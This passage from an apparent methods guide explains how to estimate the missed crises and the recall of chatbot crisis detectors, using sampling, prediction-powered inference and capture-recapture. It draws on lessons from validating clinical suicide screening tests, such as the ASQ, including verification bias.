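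Marchant and Rubinstein tested their method on seven datasets, the most uneven of which had one positive case for every 3,381 negatives. They estimated the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. With 2,000 labels, their method was the best or tied for best on all but one dataset. It did about as well as ordinary importance sampling where the original scores were accurate, since there was little left to learn. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found a larger benefit on images of handwritten numbers. With 1,400 labels, adaptive importance sampling was 12.8 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 9.3 times for their own method.

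Poms and colleagues also use each batch of labels to improve how they convert raw scores into probabilities. For categories that made up 0.1% or less of the images, their method needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods, though some of that reduction comes from the restriction to high-scoring images.

Adaptive sampling can learn only from the misses reviewers find. In the running example, the first few hundred reviews of the top stratum would produce several misses, enough to show whether its scores were too high or too low. Reviews of the bottom stratum would produce none, so an adaptive method might reasonably assign fewer reviews there. The method is therefore useful for correcting badly calibrated scores among likely misses, but it does little to uncover misses that got low scores. Operators also have to wait for each batch of labels before choosing the next cases to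 review, which is awkward if clinicians review in large batches.

### Adding machine labels to human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* uses machine labels in the estimate itself, not only to choose what people read. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes it as combining a small number of human annotations with many machine-generated ones. A hospital could use it to estimate how common a disease is from a model's predictions for every patient and confirmed diagnoses for a few.

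For a crisis audit, the simplest version has a language model label all *U* unflagged conversations, while people label a random sample of *n*. The estimated number of misses is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{\text{all } U} f_i + \frac{U}{n} \sum_{\text{sample}} (y_i - f_i)$$

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the model labels conversation *i* a crisis and 0 if not, and *y*ᵢ is the human label. The first part counts the machine's crises. The second uses the human sample to estimate how far that count is wrong, so the result is unbiased even if the machine is poor.

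Precision then depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. When crises are rare, disagreements may far outnumber misses. In the earlier example, a language model labelled 1,500 unflagged conversations as crises, of which 150 were real, and overlooked the other 50 misses. That makes 1,400 disagreements, compared with 200 misses. With 3,000 human labels, the standard error would be 678, more than two and a half times what it would be if the operator ignored the machine.

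This simple version of prediction-powered inference improves on using the human labels alone only if more than half of the conversations that the machine labels as crises really are crises. An operator can avoid doing worse than the human labels alone by giving the machine labels less weight. In the example, it is best to count each machine-labeled crisis as a tenth of a crisis, but that reduces the variance by only 7.5%. The method works much better for common outcomes, where even an imperfect model's labels match human labels in most of the cases that matter.

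For rare outcomes, it makes more sense to use the machine labels to guide the sampling as well. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) combined a language model's predictions with three survey methods to estimate the yearly number of hate crimes in Swedish police reports and how much the police under-report them. One method has the same form as the formula above, while the other two use the predictions to sample likely hate crimes more often or to form strata. They conclude that the approach can be very efficient if labelled training data is available.

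In the running example, reviewers could read all 1,500 conversations that the language model labelled as crises and a random 1,500 of the rest. The standard error would be 181, about the same as with three strata of 1,000 reviews each. All of that error would come from the 50 misses that the language model had labelled harmless.

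## Capture-recapture: estimating misses from the overlap between detectors

Even the best of these sampling plans requires people to read tens of thousands of harmless conversations to find a few misses. Capture-recapture replaces most of that reading with a second detector. The operator runs both detectors on the same conversations and has people check the flags. The operator then uses the number of crises both detectors found to estimate how many neither found.

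### From fish to crises

Biologists developed the method to count wild animals. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) describes a biologist who marks seven fish, releases them and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry a mark, the first batch probably contained about 40% of all the fish. The total is then 7 ÷ 0.4, or about 17.

For crises, let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers that detectors A and B find, and *m* the number they both find. The estimated total is

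$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m}$$

This is the *Lincoln-Petersen estimator*, named after Carl Petersen and Frederick Lincoln, who worked on it in 1896 and 1930 respectively. The fraction *m* ÷ *n*_B is detector A's recall on the crises that B found. Capture-recapture is therefore a recall test in which B supplies the test cases. It gives the right answer only if A is as likely to find those cases as it is to find crises in general.

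In the running example, detector A finds 800 of the 1,000 crises. Suppose B finds 600, independently of A.

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 480 | 320 | 800 |
| A misses | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The operator knows every number in the table except those that depend on the 80 crises both detectors missed. The formula gives 800 × 600 ÷ 480 = 1,000 crises in total, and A's recall is 480 ÷ 600, or 80%.

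In 1951 Douglas Chapman published a version that is less biased when the counts are small:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_A + 1)(n_B + 1)}{m + 1} - 1$$

Chapman's formula makes almost no difference when the counts are in the hundreds (999.8 instead of 1,000). But if the detectors had found eight and six crises with none in common, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would require dividing by zero, while Chapman's would give an estimate of 62 crises in total.

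The usual 95% interval around Chapman's estimate runs from 975 to 1,025 crises, which puts A's recall between 78% and 82%. If B raises false alarms at the same rate as A, reviewers would need to read about 21,000 flagged conversations to get this estimate. The best stratified audit in the previous section required 119,000 conversations and was slightly less precise.

### When both detectors favour explicit wording

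These estimates depend on the two detectors being independent. Suppose both are good at recognising explicit statements and bad at recognising veiled ones, so that their overlap is 560 crises instead of 480. The estimated total falls to 857, and A's recall appears to be 93% when it is really 80%. Together the detectors have found 840 different crises, so the operator concludes that they missed 17, when they really missed 160.

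We can't detect the problem from the interval or the counts. The interval runs from 847 to 867, narrower than before, because the method treats a large overlap as strong evidence that the detectors have found nearly everything. Two lists give only three counts (A only, B only and both) for estimating three unknowns, so the model can fit perfectly even when an assumption is false, as with two tests in a latent class model.

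Even if the detectors aren't independent, A's recall can be at most 800 ÷ 840, or about 95%, because B found 40 confirmed crises that A missed.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for capture-recapture: a closed population, reliable matching, independent lists and an equal chance for every case to enter each list. Crisis detection also requires every case on the lists to be a real crisis.

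| Condition | Example of a failure | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Closed population | B also scans conversations that A never received | Too high |
| Correct matching | The operator fails to match two records of the same crisis | Too high |
| | The operator matches records of two different crises | Too low |
| No false positives | Each list contains harmless conversations that the other doesn't | Too high |
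| Independence | Crises on one list are more likely to be on the other | Too low |
| | Crises on one list are less likely to be on the other | Too high |
| Equal catchability | Some crises are easier for both detectors to find | Too low |

If the estimated total is too high, A's estimated recall will be too low, and vice versa. Unequal catchability doesn't bias the estimate if it affects only one list. For example, if B found every kind of crisis equally often, it wouldn't matter that A is better at finding explicitly worded ones.

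Matching is simple when both detectors scan the same numbered conversations, but harder when one list comes from support emails or a helpline, because those records may not identify the conversation. If the operator failed to match 24 of the 480 shared crises, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,053.

Gadrich and Katriel show that two inspectors' counts can be enough to estimate how many defects were missed, even when nobody can match individual defects. Each inspector counts the defects in many separate items, and the more defects they both find, the more closely their counts rise and fall together. An operator could compare two detectors' daily counts of crises in the same way. But those counts would also rise together on busy days, which would inflate the estimated overlap and make the estimate of total crises too low.

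### Why two sources are rarely independent

Detectors can be independent within each kind of crisis and still be dependent overall. In the mix used earlier, detector A flags 90% of the 800 explicit crises and 40% of the 200 veiled ones. Suppose detector B flags 70% and 20%, independently of A within each kind. Their flags overlap on 504 explicit crises and 16 veiled ones, or 520 in total. The estimate is then 923 crises, and A's recall appears to be 87%.

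Veiled language seems to be a common weakness of text classifiers. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) found that language models can handle explicit suicidal content but struggle with implicit expressions. *YouthSafe* (2025), which tests moderation models on risks to young people, found several categories where every existing model missed many unsafe cases. In one, the existing models missed more than 53%, and OpenAI's moderation model missed 99%. A new model built for these risks missed 4%. A detector developed for a different purpose may therefore be a better second source than another general one.

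Using a model from a different company helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging how the sentences in 1,000 pairs were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculates that the nine models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent ones.

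The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. In the example where the detectors share 560 crises, the correlation between their misses is 0.41, so that example is not an extreme one. (Judging sentence pairs is a different task from finding crises, so the comparison is only rough.)

More accurate models may be even less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

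User reports don't rely on a classifier's reading of the text, but whether a user reports a crisis is probably not independent of whether a classifier flags it. People who write openly about suicide may also be more willing to ask for help, and a crisis banner might prompt some of them to contact support. Both would increase the overlap. But some users may complain because the app did not respond, which would reduce it. If A and a list of 600 user reports shared only 400 crises, the estimate would be 1,200 and A's recall would appear to be 67%. If the operator doesn't know which effect is stronger, they can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

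A second source helps most when it misses events for different reasons than the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to count actions by AI agents that were missing from every log. Two of the logs lost records in the same outages. When the estimate used only those two, its 95% interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run raised this to 269.

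For crises, the equivalent might be a follow-up questionnaire, which doesn't depend on how people word their messages. But even with this kind of evidence, estimates can be wrong without anyone noticing. In simulations, Theodoro made the logs a fifth more likely to lose actions that the end-of-run record also could not show. The intervals became only slightly wider, but the share containing the true number fell to 19%.

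### Separate estimates and third lists

If the operator knows what makes some crises easier to find, it can group crises by that characteristic and estimate each group's total separately. In the example with 520 shared crises, the estimates are 720 × 560 ÷ 504 = 800 for explicit crises and 80 × 40 ÷ 16 = 200 for veiled ones, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes a general form of this approach, in which the lists need to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics.

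The separate estimates are less precise, because an overlap of only 16 veiled crises gives a margin of about 60 either way. Crises may also differ in ways that nobody recorded. If 300 more were written in a private code that neither detector could read, they would not appear on any list, and the estimate would still be 1,000.

With three lists, the operator can also estimate some of the dependence. Each crisis falls into one of eight groups, according to which detectors flagged it, and only the group that all three missed is unknown. A *log-linear model* expresses the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms, one for each list and one for each pair of lists that tend to overlap. Stephen Fienberg developed this approach for counting populations in 1972. If the model includes all three pairs, the missing group is

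$$\hat{n}_{000} = \frac{n_{111} \times n_{100} \times n_{010} \times n_{001}}{n_{110} \times n_{101} \times n_{011}}$$

where, for example, *n*₁₁₀ is the number of crises that A and B flagged and C missed.

Suppose detector C flags half of the explicit crises and a tenth of the veiled ones. The three detectors together find about 902 crises. The formula adds about 50 for those they miss, but they actually miss about 98. The resulting estimate of 950 is still better than the 923 from A and B alone. The model assumes that the dependence between any two detectors is the same whether or not the third flagged the crisis. That is false here because nearly all the crises C flags are explicit, while those it misses are a mix of explicit and veiled.

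The operator still has to decide which terms to include. Software often picks the model that best fits the observed groups, with a penalty for extra terms. Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) object in *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* that this judges a model by the cases on the lists, when the purpose is to estimate the cases missing from them. Several models can fit about equally well yet give different totals.

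### Lower bounds and ranges

In 1987 Anne Chao published an estimator for cases that are not equally easy to catch. When many lists have similar recall, it gives

$$\hat{N} = n + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

Here *n* is the number of different crises found, *f*₁ the number on exactly one list and *f*₂ the number on exactly two. The formula uses only *f*₁ and *f*₂ to estimate the misses, because crises that many detectors found are probably the least like those that every detector missed. If detectors find 900 crises, with 120 on exactly one list and 180 on exactly two, Chao's formula gives an estimated total of 940. The true total is likely to be higher if some crises are harder to find than others, so researchers treat the estimate as a lower bound.

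False positives can make this bound too high, because a harmless conversation is likely to be on only one list. If 30 of the 120 were harmless, the formula would give about 893 without them. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* describes a similar problem in collaborative databases, where one person who adds many entries at once can make the estimated total too high.

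A *sensitivity analysis* calculates the total under different assumptions about dependence. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which is the odds that B flags a crisis that A flagged, divided by the odds that B flags one that A missed. An odds ratio of 1 means that the detectors are independent. For a given odds ratio θ,

$$\hat{N} = n + \theta \times \frac{n_{10} \times n_{01}}{n_{11}}$$

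The table applies this formula to the detectors that share 560 crises.

| Odds ratio | Estimated total | A's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 849 | 94% |
| 1 | 857 | 93% |
| 2 | 874 | 92% |
| 5 | 926 | 86% |
| 9.3 (the true value) | 1,000 | 80% |
| 20 | 1,183 | 68% |

*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes that researchers state the lowest and highest odds ratios they consider plausible and report the resulting range of totals. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) extends this method to more lists, with a limit on how wrong the log-linear model's last assumption can be.

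Choosing the limits is the hard part. In Theodoro's live test, where the sources failed for different reasons, the odds ratio needed to get the right answer was between 0.83 and 1.29 in half the runs. For the two detectors that share 520 crises, it is 2.8. An operator could run its detectors on a set of known crises and count how often both fail, but the result would apply to real conversations only if the test set contained a realistic proportion of veiled crises.

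### Removing false positives

Capture-recapture greatly overestimates the number of crises if the operator enters all flags instead of only confirmed crises. In the running example, A raises 10,790 flags. If B also has a 1% false-alarm rate, it raises 10,590. If their false alarms are independent, only about 100 would coincide, so the detectors would share about 580 flags and the estimate would be about 197,000 crises.

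The operator can correct all three counts by multiplying each by its own precision. Reviewers could read a sample of each detector's flags and all 580 shared ones. A's precision of 7.4% would be wrong for the shared flags, because 83% of those are crises. In practice the precision of the shared flags would probably be lower than 83%, since harmless song lyrics or dark jokes might well set off both detectors.

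Checking that cases are real doesn't make the data sources independent. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* combined capture-recapture with validation to adjust for false positives in records of whooping cough. Every pair of data sources was still dependent, so the model needed a term for each pair.

### Results from simulations and disease surveillance

Braeye and colleagues tested five types of estimator on simulated outbreaks of 5,000 cases, each monitored by three surveillance systems, such as a network of laboratories. They made the systems dependent in three ways: older patients were more likely to enter all three systems, patients near participating laboratories were easier to detect, and some systems passed cases on to others.

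No estimator was accurate in every scenario. With all three sources of dependence, a log-linear model with every pair of lists underestimated the total by an average of 1,416 cases (28%). The most successful methods estimated 75% to 82% of the true number. Some of those overestimated the total when there was little dependence, so an operator couldn't choose one safely without knowing how dependent its lists were. Still, almost every method came closer to the truth than counting the different cases on the lists.

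Braeye and colleagues then applied the estimators to serious pneumococcal infections among Belgians aged 50 or over. A laboratory network had recorded 1,505 cases, the national reference centre 2,166 and a hospital study 735. Together, the three lists covered 2,779 different patients. The lists were clearly not independent, since laboratories and hospitals were encouraged to send samples to the reference centre. Four methods that had done well in the most complex simulation gave totals from 3,512 to 4,580. The reference centre's recall could therefore have been anywhere from 47% to 62%, before allowing for sampling error or any bias the methods shared.

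The choice of model matters less when the lists are nearly complete. In *Mortality from malaria in France, 2005 to 2014*, three sources together identified 161 deaths, and six log-linear models gave totals between 167 and 173. But the estimates would have been just as close to each other if there had been other deaths that none of the three sources could record.

### Making one list a random sample

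An operator can guarantee independence by drawing one of the lists at random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this an *anchor stream*. The operator draws a random sample from all cases, regardless of what the detector flagged, and reviewers read it. Every crisis then has the same chance of entering the sample, so a detector that favours explicit wording, however strongly, does not distort the estimate.

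However, a random sample contains very few crises. In the running example, 10,000 random conversations would include about ten. If the detector had flagged eight of those ten, its estimated recall would be 80%, with an interval from roughly 44% to 97%.

The operator can do somewhat better if it has already confirmed all the crises among the detector's flags. Only the misses then have to be scaled up:

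$$\hat{N} = T + \frac{x}{\psi}$$

Here *T* is the number of confirmed crises that the detector flagged, *x* is the number of misses in the random sample, and *ψ* is the share of all conversations that were sampled. With *T* = 800 and two misses in a 1% sample, the estimate is 800 + 2 ÷ 0.01 = 1,000 crises, and the interval for recall narrows to about 53% to 97%. The calculation is the same as in a random audit of unflagged conversations, so reaching a given precision takes just as much reading.

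Doerfler and colleagues compared three estimators in simulations with 500 cases among 10,000 people. A non-random first list included about 38% of the cases, and the anchor stream was a random 10% of the population. The formula above is for the simplest form of the design, and they used a closely related formula.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 501 | 89 |
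| Random sample alone | 499 | 65 |
| Anchor stream | 500 | 52 |

All three estimators were right on average. Chapman's estimator was the least precise because it uses only the overlap, not the known sampling rate.

They also applied the method to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta to estimate how many had a recurrence. Confirmed hospital reports showed 64 recurrences. Reviewers read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, of which only 12 were among the 64. The anchor-stream estimate was 161.5 recurrences, with an interval from 130 to 204, so the hospital reports included about 40% of them. Chapman's formula gave almost the same total, 159, but a wider interval, from 120 to 263. A sample of 200 patients was enough because about one in six had a recurrence. In the running example, reviewers would have to read about 31,000 random conversations to find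 31 crises.

The first list can contain false positives. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaces *T* with the number of flags multiplied by their precision, and estimates that precision from the flagged cases that are also in the random sample. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include only about 108 flags, so the operator of a crisis detector would do better to estimate precision from a separate, larger sample of flags.

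Errors in the random sample are more serious. In a 2023 paper on infectious diseases, Ge and colleagues correct for them using the test's known recall and specificity. For rare crises, an operator would need to know the specificity almost exactly, as with Rogan and Gladen's correction.

An operator with several detectors can treat them as one by counting a crisis as found if any of them flagged it. Ge and colleagues (2022) point out that the estimate is then valid no matter how dependent the detectors are on one another. In the example where A and B share 560 crises, together they miss 160, compared with 200 for A alone. With a 1% random sample, combining them would reduce the standard error of the total from about 141 to 126, but reviewers would have to check about 10,000 more flags.

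Random selection makes the sample independent of the detector, but the reviewers' errors may still be correlated with the detector's. If reviewers overlook the same veiled crises as the detector, they will overestimate its recall no matter how large the sample is, as in the latent class example.

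## How clinical screening tests are validated

Hospitals have the same problem with screening tests. They examine the patients a test flags, but the patients it misses go home with everyone else it didn't flag. Clinical researchers have standard study designs for measuring recall and have learned from their own mistakes how those measurements go wrong.

### The full design and the two-phase design

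In the *full design*, every participant gets both the screening test and the reference standard, so recall can be calculated by counting. *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (2012) is an example. In three children's emergency departments, 524 patients aged 10 to 21 answered 17 candidate questions and filled in the Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire, the reference standard. The researchers kept the four yes-or-no questions, about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts, that together best matched it. According to the US National Institute of Mental Health, the questionnaire has 30 questions and is too long for emergency visits.

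Giving every participant the reference standard gets expensive when it is a clinical interview or a biopsy and most participants are healthy. In the *two-phase design*, everyone takes the screening test, but only those who screen positive and a random sample of those who screen negative get the reference standard.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are suicidal, and the test flags 450 of those and 950 others. The full design would require 10,000 interviews, while interviewing all 1,400 positives and a random tenth of the 8,600 negatives would require 2,260. Clinicians would find about five of the 50 suicidal patients the test missed. Each of the five counts as ten, so estimated recall is 450 ÷ (450 + 50), or 90%. The exact interval, calculated as for a random audit, runs from about 79% to 97%.

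The random tenth is an audit sample, and the weights work as they did in the earlier audits. If the researchers left them out, they would calculate 450 ÷ 455 and report a recall of 99%.

### Verification bias

Many studies make this mistake in a less obvious form, because doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone whose test was normal. *Verification bias* is the distortion caused by checking flagged cases against the reference standard more often than unflagged ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer screening programme for 500 people.

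| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent recall of 91%. But three quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the missed cancers went uncounted.

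In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction, which assumes that the people without a biopsy have cancer as often as the people with the same scan result who had one:

$$\text{corrected recall} = \frac{n_{+}\,q_{+}}{n_{+}\,q_{+} + n_{-}\,q_{-}}$$

Here *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of people with positive and negative tests, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are the shares of biopsies in each group that found cancer. The formula gives a sensitivity of 67 ÷ (67 + 50), or 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The scan therefore missed almost half of the cancers and raised few false alarms, although it had first appeared to be a sensitive test that raised many.

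The correction requires checking the true status of at least some people who screened negative. King, Harness and colleagues (2025) note in *Suicide Prevention in Youth* that until recently, most studies of suicide screening for young people either measured only current suicidal thoughts or reported outcomes only for those who screened positive. Studies that follow up only the positives can measure precision but not recall.

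### When the correction depends on a few cases

Each of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represents ten people, so each cancer found in them adds ten to the estimated number of missed cancers. Cronin and Vickers show how much the result depends on that count.

| Cancers found in 40 biopsies after a normal scan | Corrected recall |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
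| 0 | 100% |

Chance alone could easily produce two cancers instead of five. The exact interval for five in 40 runs from 4% to 27%, so recall could be anywhere from about 38% to 80%. The earlier audits of 3,000 conversations had the same problem.

Cronin and Vickers then simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test by its *area under the curve*, the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect test would get 1. This test got 0.75. They hid the true status of about 90% of the patients, mostly those with low scores, and applied the correction to the rest. In five tries with the same 5,000 patients, the correction gave values from 0.55 (nearly useless) to 0.85 (very good).

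Across 2,000 simulated studies, the average estimate was close to the true value, but the 95% intervals contained that value only 77% of the time. The study of 5,000 patients was about as precise as a study of 100 patients in which everyone was verified.

Verifying more patients helps only if it finds more missed cases. When Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of patients but almost none of those with the lowest 40% of scores, the intervals contained the true value 67% of the time. When they verified only 10% but spread them more evenly across the scores, the intervals contained it 93% of the time. An operator that reads every flagged conversation and almost no others has the same problem as in the first case, however many conversations it reads.

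Published recall estimates vary in how much they would change if a study had found a few more or fewer misses. A 2004 study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, because none of the women who tested negative and had a follow-up examination turned out to have the disease. If one had, corrected recall would have been 70%. A 2002 study of heart scans found 32 misses and reported a corrected recall of 65%. Finding 25 misses would have given 68%, and finding 40 would have given 62%.

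Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't help, because resampling data that contains no misses never produces one. An exact interval works better. If 40 random biopsies found no cancer, there could still be about 30 cancers among the 400 people with normal scans, according to the rule of three, and recall could be as low as 69%. This estimate is valid only if the 40 are a random sample.

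### When doctors choose whom to check

Doctors usually choose which patients with negative tests to examine further, and they tend to choose those who seem ill for other reasons. When they do, the Begg-Greenes correction overestimates how many cases the test misses.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) gives an example of the error in a test that examines cells drawn from breast tumours with a needle. Of 771 tumours that tested negative, pathologists examined tissue from 139 and found 24 cancers (17%). The correction applied the same rate to the other 632 tumours, which added an estimated 109 cancers and lowered recall from 97% to 86%.

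But doctors had followed 472 of those 632 tumours with imaging for 18 months and found one cancer. At a rate of 17%, about 80 would have been cancers. Imaging is less reliable than a tissue examination, but it would have to miss nearly all cancers to explain that gap. It seems much more likely that doctors sent the suspicious cases for tissue examination, and that the uncorrected 97%, which includes the follow-up results, is closer to the truth.

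A chatbot operator could make a far larger error of this kind. If staff read 50 unflagged conversations that users had complained about and found ten crises, applying that 20% rate to all 989,210 unflagged conversations in the running example would give nearly 198,000 misses instead of 200.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 403 men who each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. All three tests were negative for 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted something on his scan. The biopsy found no significant cancer, so the correction for verification bias treated the other 220 as having none either, and it estimated the recall of magnetic resonance imaging at 88%. If his biopsy had found significant cancer, the same formula would have estimated the recall at about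 7%.

Day and colleagues report that correcting for verification bias hardly changed recall, but only one of 221 men had a biopsy, so the data could not have shown much of a change. They also repeat the usual advice to give the reference standard to a random sample of people who test negative.

### Four questions and several recall figures

The four ASQ questions had a recall of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6% when measured against the longer questionnaire. Hospitals still rely on this result. For example, Cotter, Noor and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Universal Suicide Screening in the Hospital Setting*, a study of 76,924 screenings at a medical centre in the southeastern US. In that study, 97% of adults and 93% of younger patients screened negative.

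The figure is probably too high, even for patients like the original 524. The researchers chose the four best questions using these same patients' answers, which tends to inflate it. The questionnaire also asks about much the same thing on the same visit, so a patient who hides suicidal thoughts when answering the four questions will probably hide them on the questionnaire too.

Later events provide a more independent standard. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, studied 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18 in the children's emergency department of Johns Hopkins Hospital. Nurses asked the ASQ questions when patients arrived. From 2013 to 2016, they were supposed to screen only patients with psychiatric or behavioural problems. In 2017 and 2018, they also screened patients aged 10 or over who came for any other reason.

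The researchers then looked for patients who returned to the same department with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and checked state death records. Of the patients who returned for these reasons within three months, 76.5% had screened positive at the first visit. This share, the recall, was 85% in the years of selective screening and 60% in the years of universal screening. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents*, Brent, Horowitz and colleagues (2023) report a recall of 67% from a later study in the same department.

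Brent and colleagues gave the ASQ to adolescents at 15 emergency departments and had interviewers phone 2,740 of them or their parents three months later. Of the 163 who had attempted suicide, 155 had screened positive, a recall of 95%. This result doesn't fit the pattern of the ASQ detecting current suicidal thoughts well and future crises less well. Measured recall depends on the choice of standard, but also on how researchers follow patients up and which patients they include.

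### Judging a test by what happens later

Breast cancer screening programmes have long used follow-up to count the cancers they miss. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a negative mammogram and before the next scheduled one. If a programme finds 80 cancers at screening and 20 more appear in the interval, its recall is roughly 80%. But some of the 20 may have been too small to see on the mammogram, or not yet there. Radiologists therefore often recheck the earlier images to see which cancers were visible. If five of the 20 developed after the mammogram, recall would be 80 out of 95, or 84%.

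New crises are a bigger problem in suicide screening, because suicidal thoughts can come and go within days. Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, followed 19,653 young emergency patients for six months to two and a half years. The hospital gave them the ASQ and, if the result was positive but not urgent, a second set of questions. This procedure flagged only 37% of the 495 patients whose records later showed a suicide attempt. The others were not necessarily all misses, because some may have had no suicidal thoughts on the day they were screened.

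A shorter follow-up reduces this problem but leaves fewer events to count. DeVylder and colleagues' figures imply only about 45 returns within three months in the years of universal screening, so the interval around their 60% runs from 44% to 74%.

Researchers also lose track of people. Brent and colleagues could not get follow-up information for 30% of the adolescents, and those who had come with psychiatric problems were more likely to be lost. DeVylder and colleagues couldn't see visits to other hospitals. Lost cases bias the estimate of recall if flagged and unflagged cases are lost at different rates. Suppose 100 patients attempt suicide and the test had flagged 80 of them. If researchers learn of all 80 but only half of the other 20, recall appears to be 80 out of 90, or 89%, instead of 80%.

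Helping people who screen positive can make a good test look bad. At Johns Hopkins, a positive screen led to further evaluation and referrals where appropriate. Any suicide attempt this prevented would have counted as a catch, and without it the patient counts as a false alarm. If a test has a true recall *r* and the help prevents a share *h* of the events among flagged people, then

$$\text{measured recall} = \frac{r(1-h)}{r(1-h) + (1-r)}$$

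If true recall is 80% and help prevents half of the detected events, measured recall is 67%. If the help always worked, measured recall would be zero.

The help given to flagged patients probably explains little of the gap between 96.9% and 76.5%. For the true figure to be 96.9%, that help would have had to prevent about 90% of flagged patients' return visits at Johns Hopkins. King and colleagues' review found no overall reduction in suicidal thoughts or attempts in any of the recent large trials of treatments for suicidal adolescents. Staff may also have told flagged patients to come back if they felt worse, which would have increased the number of return visits counted as catches.

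Helping flagged patients can also distort a comparison between two tests. Aseltine and colleagues compared the screening questions with an algorithm that used medical records and flagged the same number of patients. The algorithm identified 51% of those who later attempted suicide. But only patients flagged by the questions were due for extra help. If that help prevented any attempts, it would have lowered the questions' measured recall more than the algorithm's.

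Breast screening largely avoids the problem because a biopsy confirms each flagged cancer before treatment starts, so only missed cancers have to be found through follow-up. A chatbot operator could do the same by having clinicians confirm flagged crises immediately and waiting for later events among unflagged users. But flagged users would then count as crises if they had suicidal thoughts, while unflagged users would count only if they attempted suicide. In the earlier example of 100 suicidal users, recall was 48% by interview and 50% by outcome. Mixing the two standards would give 48 catches and only two misses (the unflagged users who later attempted suicide), for a recall of 96%.

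Researchers call this *differential verification*. El Chamieh and colleagues recommend analysing the data separately for each standard when a study can't avoid it.

### Clear-cut cases and difficult ones

A test appears more accurate when the sick participants are obviously sick and the healthy ones obviously healthy. This is called a *spectrum effect*. The case-control studies of suicide prediction described earlier are extreme examples, and some of them compared emergency patients with healthy people.

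The ASQ's recall also varies between groups of patients. In *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026), it was only 18% for suicide attempts and deaths within 90 days of adult emergency visits at a hospital serving an American Indian community. The table lists the follow-up studies by the share of patients who screened positive.

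| Study | Patients | Event that counted | Screened positive | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goklish and colleagues | Adults | Attempt or death within 90 days | 3% | 18% |
| DeVylder and colleagues, universal screening | Aged 8 to 18 | Return to the same department within 3 months | 8% | 60% |
| Aseltine and colleagues (ASQ plus second test) | Aged 10 to 18 | Recorded attempt within up to 2.5 years | 8% | 37% |
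| DeVylder and colleagues, selective screening | Aged 8 to 18, mostly psychiatric | Return to the same department within 3 months | 31% | 85% |
| Brent and colleagues | Aged 12 to 17, 40% psychiatric | Reported attempt within 3 months | 44% | 95% |

Recall was generally higher where more patients screened positive, much as it rises when an operator lowers a detector's threshold. The questions were the same, but patients who come to hospital for psychiatric reasons are more likely to answer yes. The way the questions are asked may also matter. Brent and colleagues' patients answered on a tablet, while nurses at Johns Hopkins asked the questions, sometimes with parents in the room.

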